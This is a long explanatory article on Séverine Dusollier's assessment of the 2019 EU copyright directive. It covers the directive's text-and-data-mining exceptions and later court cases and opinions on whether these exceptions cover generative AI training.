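# Séverine Dusollier's critique of the 2019 EU copyright directive and its text-and-data-mining exceptions

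## What did the 2019 copyright directive set out to do, and how did Dusollier judge it?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) governs copyright in the "digital single market", the EU's name for an online economy in which music, films, books and services cross national borders freely. It changed the rules for research, teaching and libraries, gave newspaper publishers a new right over online uses of their articles, made large upload platforms answerable for what their users post, and set minimum terms for the contracts of authors and performers. Two of its articles permit text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data for patterns, trends and correlations. Both later became central to the European dispute over AI training. Séverine Dusollier, professor of intellectual property at Sciences Po in Paris, reviewed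 the whole directive in *The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2020). She summarized her judgment in the subtitle, "Some progress, a few bad choices, and an overall failed ambition".

### Copyright in Europe before the directive

Copyright gives the author of a work exclusive rights to authorise or forbid particular uses of it. One of these, the reproduction right, covers copying. In EU law it includes even temporary technical copies, so processing a text by computer may require permission even though reading it does not. An exception allows a particular kind of use without permission, such as quoting a novel in a review. Related rights are separate from copyright and protect performers and businesses that have invested in a recording, film or broadcast, rather than authors.

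These rights exist country by country, and a directive does not change that. It sets a standard that each member state must meet through its own legislation, according to a briefing on the legal news site JD Supra. An EU regulation, by contrast, applies directly. The EU had already tried to bring national copyright laws closer together with a directive in 2001, but it left governments a great deal of room. Quintais (2020), in *The New Copyright in the Digital Single Market Directive*, counts one mandatory exception in the 2001 directive and twenty optional ones, from which each country could choose.

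In 2013 Dusollier and five co-authors completed a study of over 580 pages for the European Commission, the EU's executive, on how eleven member states applied selected parts of the 2001 directive. In *Preliminary studies to the future EU Copyright review*, Triaille, Dusollier and colleagues (2015) give the example of a song on sale in a Polish online music store. Customers in Belgium, Italy and Austria can also reach the store, so the seller may be making the song available in four countries at once, each with its own exceptions and its own rules about who counts as the author. The team tested two remedies. Treating the sale as an act in the country of origin alone solved some problems but risked creating others. Counting only the countries whose public the store targets reduced the problems without solving any. The researchers also found the exceptions spread across four directives with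 no common regime.

The Commission had by then begun a public consultation, which ran from December 2013 to March 2014. In December 2015 it announced plans to regulate content-sharing platforms, and in September 2016 it published its proposal. Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, worked out separate positions and then negotiated until 13 February 2019. Parliament approved the compromise on 26 March and the Council on 15 April. Shapiro and Hansson (2019), in *The DSM Copyright Directive*, record that six governments voted against it (Italy, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden) and three abstained. Member states had until 7 June 2021 to pass their national laws.

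Lobbyists from all sides tried to influence the text. Quintais, who had himself signed and coordinated academic statements during the campaign, judged that publishers, record companies and music collecting societies lobbied hardest and most effectively, often contrary to the empirical research.

### Dusollier's reading of the text

Dusollier is a founding member of the European Copyright Society, a group of scholars that issues joint opinions, and a member of the CSPLA, the council that advises the French culture ministry on copyright. Her research interests include the concept of authorship and the contractual protection of authors and performers, according to a profile in PARSE Journal, which also lists a European grant for research on commons and inclusivity in property from 2014 to 2019. Her 52-page review appeared in the *Common Market Law Review* in August 2020, ten months before the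 deadline for national laws implementing the directive, so it assesses only the directive's text.

She goes through every article in three parts, which closely match the directive's own main headings.

| Part of Dusollier's review | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions adapted to digital needs | 3–7 | Text and data mining, digital teaching, preservation copies made by libraries, museums and archives |
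| EU-wide access to creative content | 8–14 | Out-of-commerce works in library and museum collections, wider collective licensing, mediation over video-on-demand licences, copies of visual art that is out of copyright |
| A working market for copyright | 15–23 | Press publishers' right, publishers' share of compensation, liability of upload platforms, contracts of authors and performers |

The exceptions in the first part are mandatory for member states, unlike the optional ones in the 2001 directive. Dusollier counts "new or reaffirmed exceptions" among the directive's means of enhancing valuable uses, and her "some progress" most likely refers to them. The fiercest arguments were about the third part, where she says the legislator tries to repair "(perceived) failures or unfairness" in the balance between the different players. Her brackets around "perceived" suggest some doubt that every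 failure was real.

Article 15 gives press publishers a related right over online uses of their publications by services such as news aggregators. It lasts two years, counted from the January after publication. The right does not cover hyperlinks, single words, very short extracts, or private and non-commercial uses by individuals. Publishers must give journalists an appropriate share of the revenue. Dusollier calls the article "an attempt to force Google News and similar platforms" to pay. Shapiro and Hansson, two lawyers at the firm Wiggin, find its rationale sound because publishers put money and organisation into reliable news. Quintais expects it to fail, pointing to unsuccessful experiments in Germany and Spain and to the danger that it will strengthen big media groups and global platforms at the expense of small ones. These positions are compatible, since there can be a good reason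 to pay publishers even if this right does not get them paid, but only Quintais offers evidence on whether it will.

Article 17 deals with the "value gap", the complaint that platforms earn money from protected works without paying rightholders a fair share. It covers services that store a large amount of user-uploaded work, organise it and promote it for profit. Dusollier gives YouTube as an example, and Quintais adds Facebook and Vimeo. When such a service gives the public access to an upload, the law now treats the service as communicating the work, so it needs the rightholder's permission. It also loses the protection from copyright liability that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's material.

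Nobody can license everything that millions of users might upload, and the directive therefore offers a way out. A platform without permission escapes liability if it shows that it has:

- made best efforts to obtain permission;
- made best efforts to keep out specific works that rightholders have identified to it;
- removed works promptly on notice and made best efforts to stop them from coming back.

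Young, small services get a lighter version, for their first three years at most.

Dusollier sums this up as a duty to get a licence or, by default, to filter content when rights owners ask. Quintais and the two Wiggin lawyers, Shapiro and Hansson, also expect filters in practice, although Article 17 rules out any general monitoring obligation. They disagree about who suffers. The article requires member states to let users rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Quintais argues that recognition software cannot judge context and will block many lawful uploads, and that complaint procedures typically do little to help. Shapiro and Hansson worry instead that those exceptions, combined, amount to a general licence for user-generated content and may breach the international rule that exceptions must be limited to special cases and must not conflict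 with a work's normal exploitation.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul Article 17's filtering and stay-down duties or, failing that, the whole article, as Cabrera Blázquez (2021) reports in *Advocate General*. The Court ruled on 26 April 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, and upheld Article 17. Dusollier's review predates that judgment, so it doesn't address the article as the Court has since interpreted it.

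The provisions that Dusollier singles out as the most promising attracted much less noise. Articles 18 to 23 concern the contract between a creator and the publisher, label or producer who exploits the work:

- Article 18 entitles authors and performers who license or transfer their exclusive rights to "appropriate and proportionate remuneration".
- Article 19 obliges the other party to report to them at least once a year on how it has used the work and what revenue it has made.
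- Article 20 lets them claim more when the agreed pay turns out disproportionately low beside the later revenues, which is why lawyers call it a best-seller clause.
- Article 21 offers a voluntary procedure for settling disputes over reporting and additional pay out of court.
- Article 22 lets them take back exclusive rights that nobody is using.
- Article 23 makes contract terms that defeat Articles 19 to 21 unenforceable.

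Quintais calls this "the real value gap", meaning the gap between creators and the companies that buy their rights. According to Shapiro and Hansson, the Commission mainly wanted to correct an imbalance of information between the two sides; Parliament added the pay principle and the right to take rights back, and the Council added the ban on contracting out.

The protection is incomplete. Article 23 does not list Article 18, so the pay principle lacks the express protection that the reporting duty has, and governments may choose their own mechanisms for implementing it. Quintais also notes that a lump sum can still count as proportionate pay, even if the legislator says it should not be the rule. "Promising" is a fair word for these rules, since so much depends on how each country implements them. The European Copyright Society thought the chapter important enough for a separate commentary.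 In *Comment of the European Copyright Society Addressing Selected Aspects of the Implementation*, Hugenholtz, Griffiths and colleagues (2020) note that the directive protects authors and performers in this way for the first time. Dusollier was one of the nineteen signatories, but this joint text is weaker evidence of her own opinion than the review.

### From harmonising to regulating

Dusollier's larger claim is that the directive changes the EU's role. Until 2019, she argues, the EU mostly harmonised rules that member states already had and strengthened the rights of the creative sector. With this directive it becomes "a genuine regulatory actor" that tries to organise a thriving market and a fair society for creations, culture and information. In the example of the Polish music store, harmonising means replacing four sets of rules with one, but a regulator also asks whether the singer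 got a decent share of the price and whether a video platform that hosts the song for free should be paying too.

Much in the text fits her description. Article 1 still refers to harmonising "further", but it adds rules for a "well-functioning marketplace", and according to the preamble that marketplace should also be fair. Article 17 creates a special liability regime for one class of company. But the shift is less clear-cut than her thesis suggests. Shapiro and Hansson point out that the contract rules all have several national antecedents, so part of the new regulation spreads what some countries already did. The legal basis is also old, since the preamble bases the directive on the treaty articles about the internal market. Völzmann, in *The EU Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market*, still introduces it to non-lawyers as a measure against legal fragmentation.

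Others have noticed the mixture of aims. *Copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2021), from the magazine of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, describes how EU copyright law acquired other objectives alongside market-building. These include a high level of protection for authors and other rightholders, which it traces to the 2001 directive. That agrees with Dusollier's account of the earlier period. Schroff is more sceptical in *The purpose of copyright*, arguing that EU reforms achieve little partly because nobody is clear about what EU copyright policy is for, and that people who debate it from the standpoint of national copyright law underestimate how far the single market defines it. If she is right, a directive that pursues fairness through single-market powers was always likely to disappoint people who judged it by fairness.

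Dusollier's abstracts are milder than her subtitle, which refers to "bad choices" and a failed ambition. In the printed abstract, she writes that the directive "has much more to offer" than its two contested articles, 15 and 17, even though it "might not succeed" in securing the digital single market it promises. In a longer version, she mentions its "incompleteness, inconsistencies and defaults" (probably in the sense of the French *défauts*, flaws), calls its agenda ambitious, and concludes that "it remains to be seen" whether the measures are fit for their purpose. She doesn't say in either abstract which articles were bad choices. Articles 15 and 17 are the obvious candidates, but she describes them there only as contested. The printed abstract suggests that the failed ambition is the digital single market itself.

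### Two other verdicts

Quintais is harsher than Dusollier on most points. In his account, a project for the single market turned into a tool of industrial policy for established rightholders, shaped more by lobbying than by evidence. His main criticism is that the directive leaves questions to licences and contracts that a legislature should settle in the public interest, and gives users too few safeguards. He draws examples from across the directive. Rightholders can opt out of the general mining exception in Article 4. Governments can switch off the teaching exception where suitable licences are on sale. Libraries must look to a licence before they may use the exception for out-of-commerce works, and Articles 15 and 17 are both meant to push platforms into licensing deals. Like Dusollier, he also lists good points, including the mandatory exceptions and some of the rules on creators' pay.

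Shapiro and Hansson see the directive as "a setback for copyright protection". They object to the new exceptions, to the bans on contracting out of them, and to what they regard as a new safe harbour for platforms in Article 17. They call the contract rules, which Dusollier finds promising, "a blow to contractual freedom".

Reactions to one technical rule show how far these verdicts depend on prior views about copyright. Under the 2001 directive, a rightholder who offered a work online on demand, on agreed terms and behind a technical lock, could block every exception. The 2019 directive removes that power for its new exceptions. Shapiro and Hansson agree with Quintais about what the rule does, but they call the change a step backwards, while Quintais welcomes it and would have gone further.

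Criticism from both sides doesn't show that the directive struck the right balance, since it may simply have several faults. The other two reviews agree with Dusollier on the point she judges most severely. Shapiro and Hansson expected national versions of the contract rules to vary, since some countries had nothing like them. Quintais expected the exceptions to remain open to cherry-picking and the text as a whole to fall short on harmonisation and legal certainty. His example is Article 12, which lets a collecting society's licence cover authors who never joined it. Upload platforms could use such licences to comply with Article 17, but each licence is valid only in its own country, so a platform that serves the whole EU would still have to clear the same song state by state.

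## How do the two text-and-data-mining exceptions work, and what is wrong with them?

Dusollier's phrase "some progress" probably refers to the mandatory exceptions, which include Articles 3 and 4. The two exceptions met a practical need. Margoni and Kretschmer (2022) report in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions* that scholars publish more than 1.5 million articles a year. No team can read them all, but software can search them for every reported interaction between two drugs. The software usually has to copy the articles, which brings in the reproduction right. Before 2019, a university could pay for a journal and still find that the licence prohibited mining.

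The Commission's 2016 proposal covered only research organisations, although its staff had considered a wider exception. The negotiators later added cultural heritage institutions. The general exception began when the Dutch delegation proposed an exception for commercial mining during the Council's discussions, according to the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The New Copyright Directive*. The Council's version left it optional for member states, but Parliament made it mandatory, and it became Article 4.

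### What the two articles permit

Article 2(2) of the European Union's directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" that analyses digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. This covers counting the adjectives in a thousand novels, as well as most machine learning. But under recital 9, nobody needs permission to mine bare facts, or to mine without making copies that copyright controls.

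When mining involves such copies, the two exceptions apply to three rights: copyright, the press publishers' new right, and the database right, which protects a company's investment in compiling a database even if the result is not creative. Both exceptions cover only copying and extraction, so a researcher may mine ten thousand articles and publish a graph, but not the articles. Publishing even a short extract can infringe copyright, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that eleven consecutive words may count as a partial copy if they express the author's own intellectual creation.

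| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any, including profit |
| Access to the content | Must be lawful | Must be lawful |
| Rightholder's opt-out | None | Possible, if express and made "in an appropriate manner" |
| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Not ruled out |
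| Keeping the copies | Securely, for research and for checking results | As long as the mining requires |

Article 2(1) defines a research organisation as a university, research institute or other body whose primary goal is research, or education that includes research. It must work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. A hospital that carries out research can qualify. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Cultural heritage institutions are publicly accessible libraries and museums, archives, and film or audio collections.

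Lawful access means access through a subscription, an open licence or another lawful route, and it includes access to anything freely available online. Publishers may protect their servers, for example against a flood of downloads, but only as far as security requires. Hugenholtz reads this limit as ruling out restrictions imposed for purely commercial reasons.

The opt-out in Article 4(3) must be express. Under recital 18, rightholders can opt out content publicly available online only by machine-readable means, such as metadata or a website's terms and conditions. For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough. Terms and conditions are an odd example because lawyers write them for people to read. The question of what a machine can read became much more pressing once AI companies began collecting web pages.

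Article 7 protects the research exception against contracts, but its protection against technical locks is weaker. Researchers may not break a lock themselves. The publisher should offer access voluntarily, and if it does not, the member state must take "appropriate measures". This procedure comes from the 2001 directive, and Dusollier called it "an empty promise" in the title of a 2003 article.

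Experience in the United Kingdom supports her. Margoni and Kretschmer checked the government's complaints procedure for locked works and found eleven complaints since 2003. Nine concerned computer programs, which the procedure does not cover. One failed because of the old rule on works offered on demand, which does not apply to the new exceptions, and one ended in a voluntary solution. Users probably did not understand the procedure, since most of the complaints fell outside it, though the low total might also mean that few people ever encountered a lock.

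### One news archive, four miners

Suppose a newspaper sells subscriptions to an online archive of everything it has printed since 1990. A team of political scientists wants to measure how the paper's language about immigration has changed. Their university subscribes, so they have lawful access and can rely on Article 3. They may download the whole archive, even if the subscription contract forbids mining, and keep it securely so that others can verify the results. They may publish their word counts, but they need another legal basis, such as the quotation exception, to print whole sentences from the articles.

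A market-research company then buys its own subscription and runs similar software to track what the paper reported about car brands. It relies on Article 4, which covers mining for profit, but it must delete the articles once the mining no longer requires them. Its subscription contract might also forbid the mining. Under Recital 18, a publisher can reserve its rights by contract if the content is not publicly available online, and it is unclear whether a paywalled archive counts as publicly available.

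If the publisher now adds a clear machine-readable reservation, the company needs a licence for any further mining, and the publisher may name a price or refuse. Nothing changes for the political scientists. Article 4 contains no rule about copies the company made earlier.

Finally, the university and the company start a joint study. Recital 11 allows research organisations to rely on private partners, including their technology, so the company may run its software on the archive for the university's research. The company may not keep the articles to improve its own brand-tracking product, because that use falls under Article 4 and the publisher has opted out. If the company also controlled the institute doing the research, for example as its main shareholder, and had preferential access to the results, the institute would lose the research exception. Article 2(1), as worded, would allow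 a partner without such control to negotiate early access to the results.

### Does mining need permission at all?

Margoni and Kretschmer object to the whole approach. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves facts and ideas free. A historian may read an archive of articles and write down the date of every strike without asking anyone, but software that collects the same dates has to copy the articles, so it needs an exception or a licence. In their view this gives facts a kind of reflected protection, because software cannot extract them without copying the protected text. They would have preferred the directive to state plainly that extracting unprotected facts from protected works infringes nothing. Article 14 of the directive offers a model, since it provides that a mere copy of an old painting attracts no new rights.

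Ducato and Strowel (2021), in *Ensuring Text and Data Mining*, look for a solution within existing law by rethinking the reproduction right through the test for infringement. According to Margoni and Kretschmer, their proposal draws on a Court of Justice ruling about music sampling, in which the court considered whether the original was still recognisable in the new work. Under that test, a table of word frequencies would clearly not infringe, because the original text would not be recognisable in it.

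This is a convincing argument about what copyright is for, but a much weaker description of EU law, because the reproduction right covers even temporary copies and the 2019 legislators worked from that definition. Hugenholtz reports that they thought an express exception was necessary for legal certainty.

There was already one partial escape, a mandatory exception in the 2001 directive for temporary copies. It applies if the copies:

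- are temporary, and transient or incidental;
- form an essential part of a technological process;
- serve only to enable a lawful use (or a transmission between third parties);
- have no independent economic significance.

The Court of Justice applied the exception for temporary copies to Infopaq, a media-monitoring service. Infopaq scanned newspapers, turned the images into text, searched for keywords and captured each hit with five words on either side. The exception covered all of this as long as the files were deleted automatically, but it did not cover printing the eleven-word extracts.

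Margoni and Kretschmer suspect that the 2019 directive has weakened the older exception for temporary copies. If mining is now reserved to rightholders, then mining outside Articles 3 and 4 may no longer be a "lawful use", and the temporary copies lose their protection. They call this effect "odd and probably unforeseen". Recital 9 states that the older exception should continue to apply to mining. A court would probably follow it, but recitals do not bind in the way articles do, so a company whose business depends on the exception still faces legal uncertainty.

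### Who cannot use the research exception

Article 3 restricts who may mine and for what purpose. A university cannot use it to monitor its own reputation in the press, and a company cannot use it for research, even if it gives the results away. Margoni and Kretschmer point out that an ordinary "non-commercial" condition would have allowed that company's research.

Dusollier's reading of the mining articles is available mainly through citations of her review, *The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market*. She is cited for the point that the research exception appears to leave out journalism, criticism and review, which democratic societies generally regard as fundamental. Page 987 is also cited for an objection to the lawful-access condition. If a whistle-blower leaks documents of public importance, anyone who wants to mine them will often lack lawful access, so the condition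 hinders the freedom to inform the public.

The objection about leaks is more serious because Article 4 does not solve it. Article 4's general exception lets a reporter mine an ordinary newspaper archive until the publisher opts out, but both articles require lawful access, so a reporter with a million leaked files may have no exception to rely on. A court cannot easily fill that gap. On Margoni and Kretschmer's account of the case law, the only limits on EU copyright are the exceptions that legislators have listed, even where fundamental rights are at stake.

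Geiger, in *The Missing Goal-Scorers in the Artificial Intelligence Team*, calls the provisions "failed" and bases his criticism on a fundamental right to research. His title compares the EU to a football team that cannot score against countries with more flexible copyright limits. If research is a fundamental right, it is hard to see why a scholar should lose it by leaving a university for a start-up. Margoni and Kretschmer give the commercial example of automated translation developers in the EU, who depend mostly on official EU documents. These are free to reuse but hardly show how people normally talk.

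Some of the gaps are smaller than critics suggest. Hugenholtz lists public broadcasters among the excluded organisations, but recital 13 counts the archives of public-sector broadcasters as heritage institutions. The restriction also supports the case for mining without payment, which recital 17 justifies on the ground that an exception for research bodies alone would do rightholders minimal harm. If Article 3 covered every company, that justification would no longer apply, and rightholders would have a much better claim to payment.

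Sharing material is a bigger difficulty for joint projects than involving a private partner, which the directive expressly allows. Article 3 permits researchers to make and keep copies, but not to make them available to the public. For peer review and joint research, recital 15 refers them to an older exception that countries may choose whether to adopt. Germany's 2017 mining law, for example, allowed researchers to share their collected texts with a defined circle of people for joint non-commercial research. A partner in a country without such a rule has less freedom, so a cross-border team may need legal advice before its members can look at the same files.

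### What researchers run into

The lawful-access condition is meant to protect subscription income, as the Commission's impact assessment explained. *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining?* (Szkalej, 2025) examines its effects using experiences from the research sector. Researchers no longer need the publisher's permission to mine works, but they often still need it to access them, and without access they can't use the exception. Publishers can no longer sell universities a separate mining licence, but the directive doesn't stop them from raising subscription prices instead. Poor universities would find the higher prices harder to afford than rich ones.

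*Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, an academic reform proposal, reports empirical data consistent with this criticism. Barriers to access, restrictions on use and the lack of common rules for cross-border projects impede researchers' work. The proposal calls for a mandatory, open-ended research exemption throughout the EU, clearer criteria for lawful access and a more flexible approach to public-private partnerships.

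Differences between national laws add to the problem. In *The Post-DSM Copyright Report* (2026), COMMUNIA compares how member states have implemented the directive and warns that these differences risk undermining the single market in research, education and access to cultural heritage. COMMUNIA campaigns for wider user rights, so it has an interest in finding such differences. But Shapiro and Hansson, who want stronger copyright, had also expected national versions to diverge, at least on contracts.

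Supporters of mining disagree on the remedy. EARE (2026), a coalition that lobbies for research and innovation, describes the two exceptions as essential in its response to the Commission's current review of the directive. It wants better implementation and no new legislative proposals. This position may be tactical, since a legislature that reopens Articles 3 and 4 could also narrow them.

### An exception that the owner can switch off

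Most copyright exceptions apply even if the rightholder objects, so a novelist cannot stop a hostile reviewer from quoting the book. The Article 4 exception, however, applies only until the rightholder opts out. Maurel (2025), in slides for a French course on text mining and AI, calls this unprecedented for an exception.

Hugenholtz thinks the opt-out "creates and legitimizes a derivative market" for mining. He writes that most content owners have no reason to sell mining rights or forbid mining, but some do, especially scientific publishers, who know that a large collection of articles contains information that no single article does. Some already sell mining as a service and are unlikely to want to license competitors. He concludes that the opt-out leaves commercial miners in the EU, including journalists and private laboratories, "at the mercy of the content owners", and he wonders whether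 innovation would have been better off without any mining exceptions.

That last step holds only if mining needed no permission beforehand. If it did, Article 4 improved the miner's position, because mining is now allowed unless the rightholder opts out. Margoni and Kretschmer call this change of default "important, but not sufficient", which seems the fairer assessment. They also noticed early on that some national versions had dropped the word "express" from the conditions for opting out. If courts in those countries accepted a routine "all rights reserved" notice as an opt-out, little would remain of the general exception there.

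Rightholders see the same change of default as a loss, because an author who does nothing now permits commercial mining for free. Member states may provide compensation for teaching uses under Article 5, but under recital 17 they should not do so for mining. The recital's reasoning about minimal harm fits only research bodies, yet its conclusion applies to both exceptions. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU* (2025) notes that opting out gives authors back the power to refuse but brings no automatic revenue.

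Bersh goes further in a student note for a Harvard law and technology journal, arguing that Article 4 violates the Berne Convention. This copyright treaty forbids its members to make the enjoyment or exercise of an author's rights depend on formalities, such as registration. Bersh argues that the opt-out is such a formality because authors must act to keep control over mining. The opt-out also creates uncertainty for both developers and authors.

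Defenders of the directive have a good answer to Bersh's objection if a mining exception would comply with the Berne Convention even without an opt-out. The convention allows exceptions to the reproduction right in special cases, provided that they do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. If a mining exception already meets these conditions, adding an opt-out can only help authors. But if it would fail without the opt-out, authors have to act to keep something the treaty already guarantees them, and Bersh's objection succeeds. The dispute therefore depends on how much commercial mining harms the market for the works. Legislators had to estimate that harm in 2019, before anyone had seen today's generative AI, and the Kluwer post argues that they could not have made an informed decision.

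## Do the exceptions cover the training of generative AI?

To train a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, a developer copies an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word. Legislators wrote Articles 3 and 4 before the public had such tools. Dusollier was one of six drafters of the European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), a joint Opinion with seventeen signatories that addresses the consequences. The Society concludes that the exceptions apply to training, though perhaps not to every step, and that they do not apply to anything that happens afterwards.

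### From the first copy to the finished product

| Stage | Do Articles 3 and 4 cover it, in the Society's view? |
|---|---|
| Collecting and preparing data | Only where the copying counts as mining |
| Training the model | Generally yes, on the same condition |
| Memorisation, when a work can be recovered from the model | Very uncertain |
| Building the model into a product and marketing it in the EU | No |
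| Generating outputs | No |

The exceptions are defences, and a company needs a defence only if it does something that copyright restricts. An activity marked "no" in the table is therefore not necessarily illegal. But if a chatbot reproduces a whole song on request, its owner cannot defend that output by arguing that the training was lawful mining.

The Society relies first on the directive's broad definition of mining. It also points to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which obliges developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4(3). That duty would make little sense if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. This second argument is weaker, because a 2024 law shows what legislators assumed by then, not what they meant in 2019. Still, a court would need a strong reason to interpret the directive in a way that left the AI Act's duty without purpose.

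The same articles permit only copying and extraction, so a company that makes works available to the public cannot rely on them to do so. They also restrict what a miner may later do with its copies.

All of this assumes that training involves copying in the legal sense. The Opinion's first footnote traces the rule that even a fleeting technical copy counts as reproduction to a 1991 directive on computer programs. It adds that the legislator could have chosen otherwise and that several scholars still challenge the choice, "including some signatories of the present letter". The footnote doesn't name them, so it doesn't show whether Dusollier is one of them. Margoni and Kretschmer, who were also on the drafting committee, had made a related argument in 2022. If these scholars' view prevailed, many steps in training would need no exception, and rightholders could no longer prevent those steps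 by opting out.

### Which harm counts

Many authors object to generative AI because its products compete with theirs. The Society considers this competition legally irrelevant to whether Article 4 applies. In its view, a court applying the international test of normal exploitation and unreasonable prejudice should ask what harm the copying for training does. Sales that a songwriter later loses to machine-made songs result from a different activity, the commercial use of the finished model. The drafters add that they are interpreting the law, not judging whether it is desirable.

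Lost income from training licences might count, however. News publishers and picture agencies already sell AI companies access to their collections, and the Society observes that the field is in effect "moving to licensing as a default". The more companies pay for training data, the harder it becomes to argue that free mining does not affect normal exploitation. The opt-out weakens this objection, since a publisher can reserve its rights and then negotiate a licence, but it is less help to an author who never hears about it.

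### Is training more than mining?

Nicola Lucchi's *Generative AI and Copyright*, a July 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, concludes that large-scale training exceeds the exceptions. It argues that the legislators had in mind software that extracts information from texts, whereas generative training absorbs the way authors express themselves in order to produce new expression. This is a strong argument about the law's purpose, but the wording gives it less support, because the definition of mining in Article 2(2) does not depend on what the miner intends to do with the information. A company that mines old car advertisements to write better ones still meets that definition.

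Lobby groups for technology companies treat the question as settled. In *Copyright & AI*, a post on the blog of the industry association CCIA, De Champris (2026) writes that Article 4 "enables AI training on publicly available content" unless a rightholder objects. CCIA Europe's *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026) praises the present rules as "a key enabler of AI innovation" and asks the Commission to preserve them. EARE also defends the existing exceptions. The Society is more cautious, because it accepts the general rule but leaves open which copies the rule covers.

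### Song lyrics inside a model

German courts have since decided some of the points the Society left open. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them, largely word for word, in reply to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It found that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this amounted to reproduction. It held that the mining exception did not apply, because the exception covers copies made to prepare an analysis, and a retrievable copy of the lyrics goes beyond that. The court also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the outputs.

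This is a first-instance judgment from one country, and it does not make training unlawful in general. It fits the Society's method of judging each stage separately. It also creates a practical difficulty, since a developer cannot easily tell in advance which texts a model will memorise, and identical training may produce an infringing copy of one song but not another.

### A research dataset and its commercial users

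The LAION case concerns an earlier stage, the collection of data. LAION is a German non-profit association that publishes vast lists of links to images on the web, with a description of each image. Companies have used these lists to train image generators. While preparing one list, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website to check that it matched its description. The website's terms forbade automated programs.

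Kneschke sued, and on 27 September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled against him, holding that the German version of the research exception covered the download. The court said that building a dataset counted as research because others could use it to gain knowledge, and LAION gave it away for free. It made no difference that companies could use it too. The higher regional court in Hamburg dismissed the appeal on 10 December 2025. It also applied the general exception, because it found that the ban in the website's terms was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the download.

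The Society, writing between the two rulings, worried that commercial developers might use research as a way around Article 4. If a non-profit body may ignore opt-outs and a company may then use what it collects, the opt-out loses much of its value. The Society's solution relies on the fact that LAION's dataset contained only the locations of the images, so a company that wants to train on them must copy them itself and needs its own legal basis for doing so. Article 4 normally provides one, but if the rightholder has opted out, the company needs a contract.

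This works well for a list of links. It is harder to apply to a dataset that contains the works themselves, and harder still to a model that a university has trained under Article 3 and a company then builds into a product. The company may never copy any images. The Society identifies the commercial use of such models as a question for further study.

It also raises the reverse problem, that opt-outs under Article 4 may reduce the material available for research. Scholars are allowed to ignore an opt-out but still need lawful access, so a publisher that reacts to AI companies by blocking all automated visitors to its website or moving everything behind a paywall may shut out scholars too.

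### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice arose from an article published by Like Company, a Hungarian business that runs a free news website about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertising. The July 2023 article was about the singer Kozsó's dream of bringing freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). A user later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, for a summary. The chatbot's answer included details that weren't in the article, describing a special pool, 25 metres long and 5 metres deep, and some critics' worries about the dolphins.

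Like Company sued Google under Article 15, the press publishers' right, and confirmed at the hearing that it does not claim copyright in the articles. A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Two were whether training a language model on press articles involves reproduction and, if so, whether Article 4 permits it. The other two concerned the answers given by Google's chatbot.

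In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, which does not list Dusollier as an author, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) describe the request as "factually murky" because it mixes up chatbots, language models and search engines. They advise the judges to concentrate on the answers. They also warn that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy in which mostly non-European multinationals sell AI as a licensed service, without settling whether creators consent or how they share in the revenue.

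Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court on the case, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He too would set the training questions aside. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers them hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles. He adds that Article 15 covers only the "online use" of press publications, which does not include training. He answers the questions anyway for completeness, and concludes that Article 4 permits training on protected works as a rule.

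*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) strongly supports the Society's main conclusion. Szpunar accepts that training involves reproduction and finds that the wording, context and purpose of the exception all cover it. He also considers training compatible with the international test for exceptions. But he warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional, and his opinion does not bind the judges, who are still deliberating. If they follow his advice completely, they will not rule on training, and a binding answer for the whole EU would have to come from a later case or new legislation.

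Szpunar is stricter about outputs. Gemini can retrieve web pages while it prepares an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation or grounding. In his view this may infringe the publisher's right in two situations:

- The chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

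Anyone may still repeat the facts in the article. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet the test. This is unsurprising because so much of the summary was invented. Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this use by leaving their articles open to everyone.

### What the AI Act adds

If training is lawful unless the rightholder objects, rightholders' protection depends largely on how they can object and whether developers respect their objections. Article 53 of the AI Act addresses both for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs (Article 53(1)(c)), and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training (Article 53(1)(d)).

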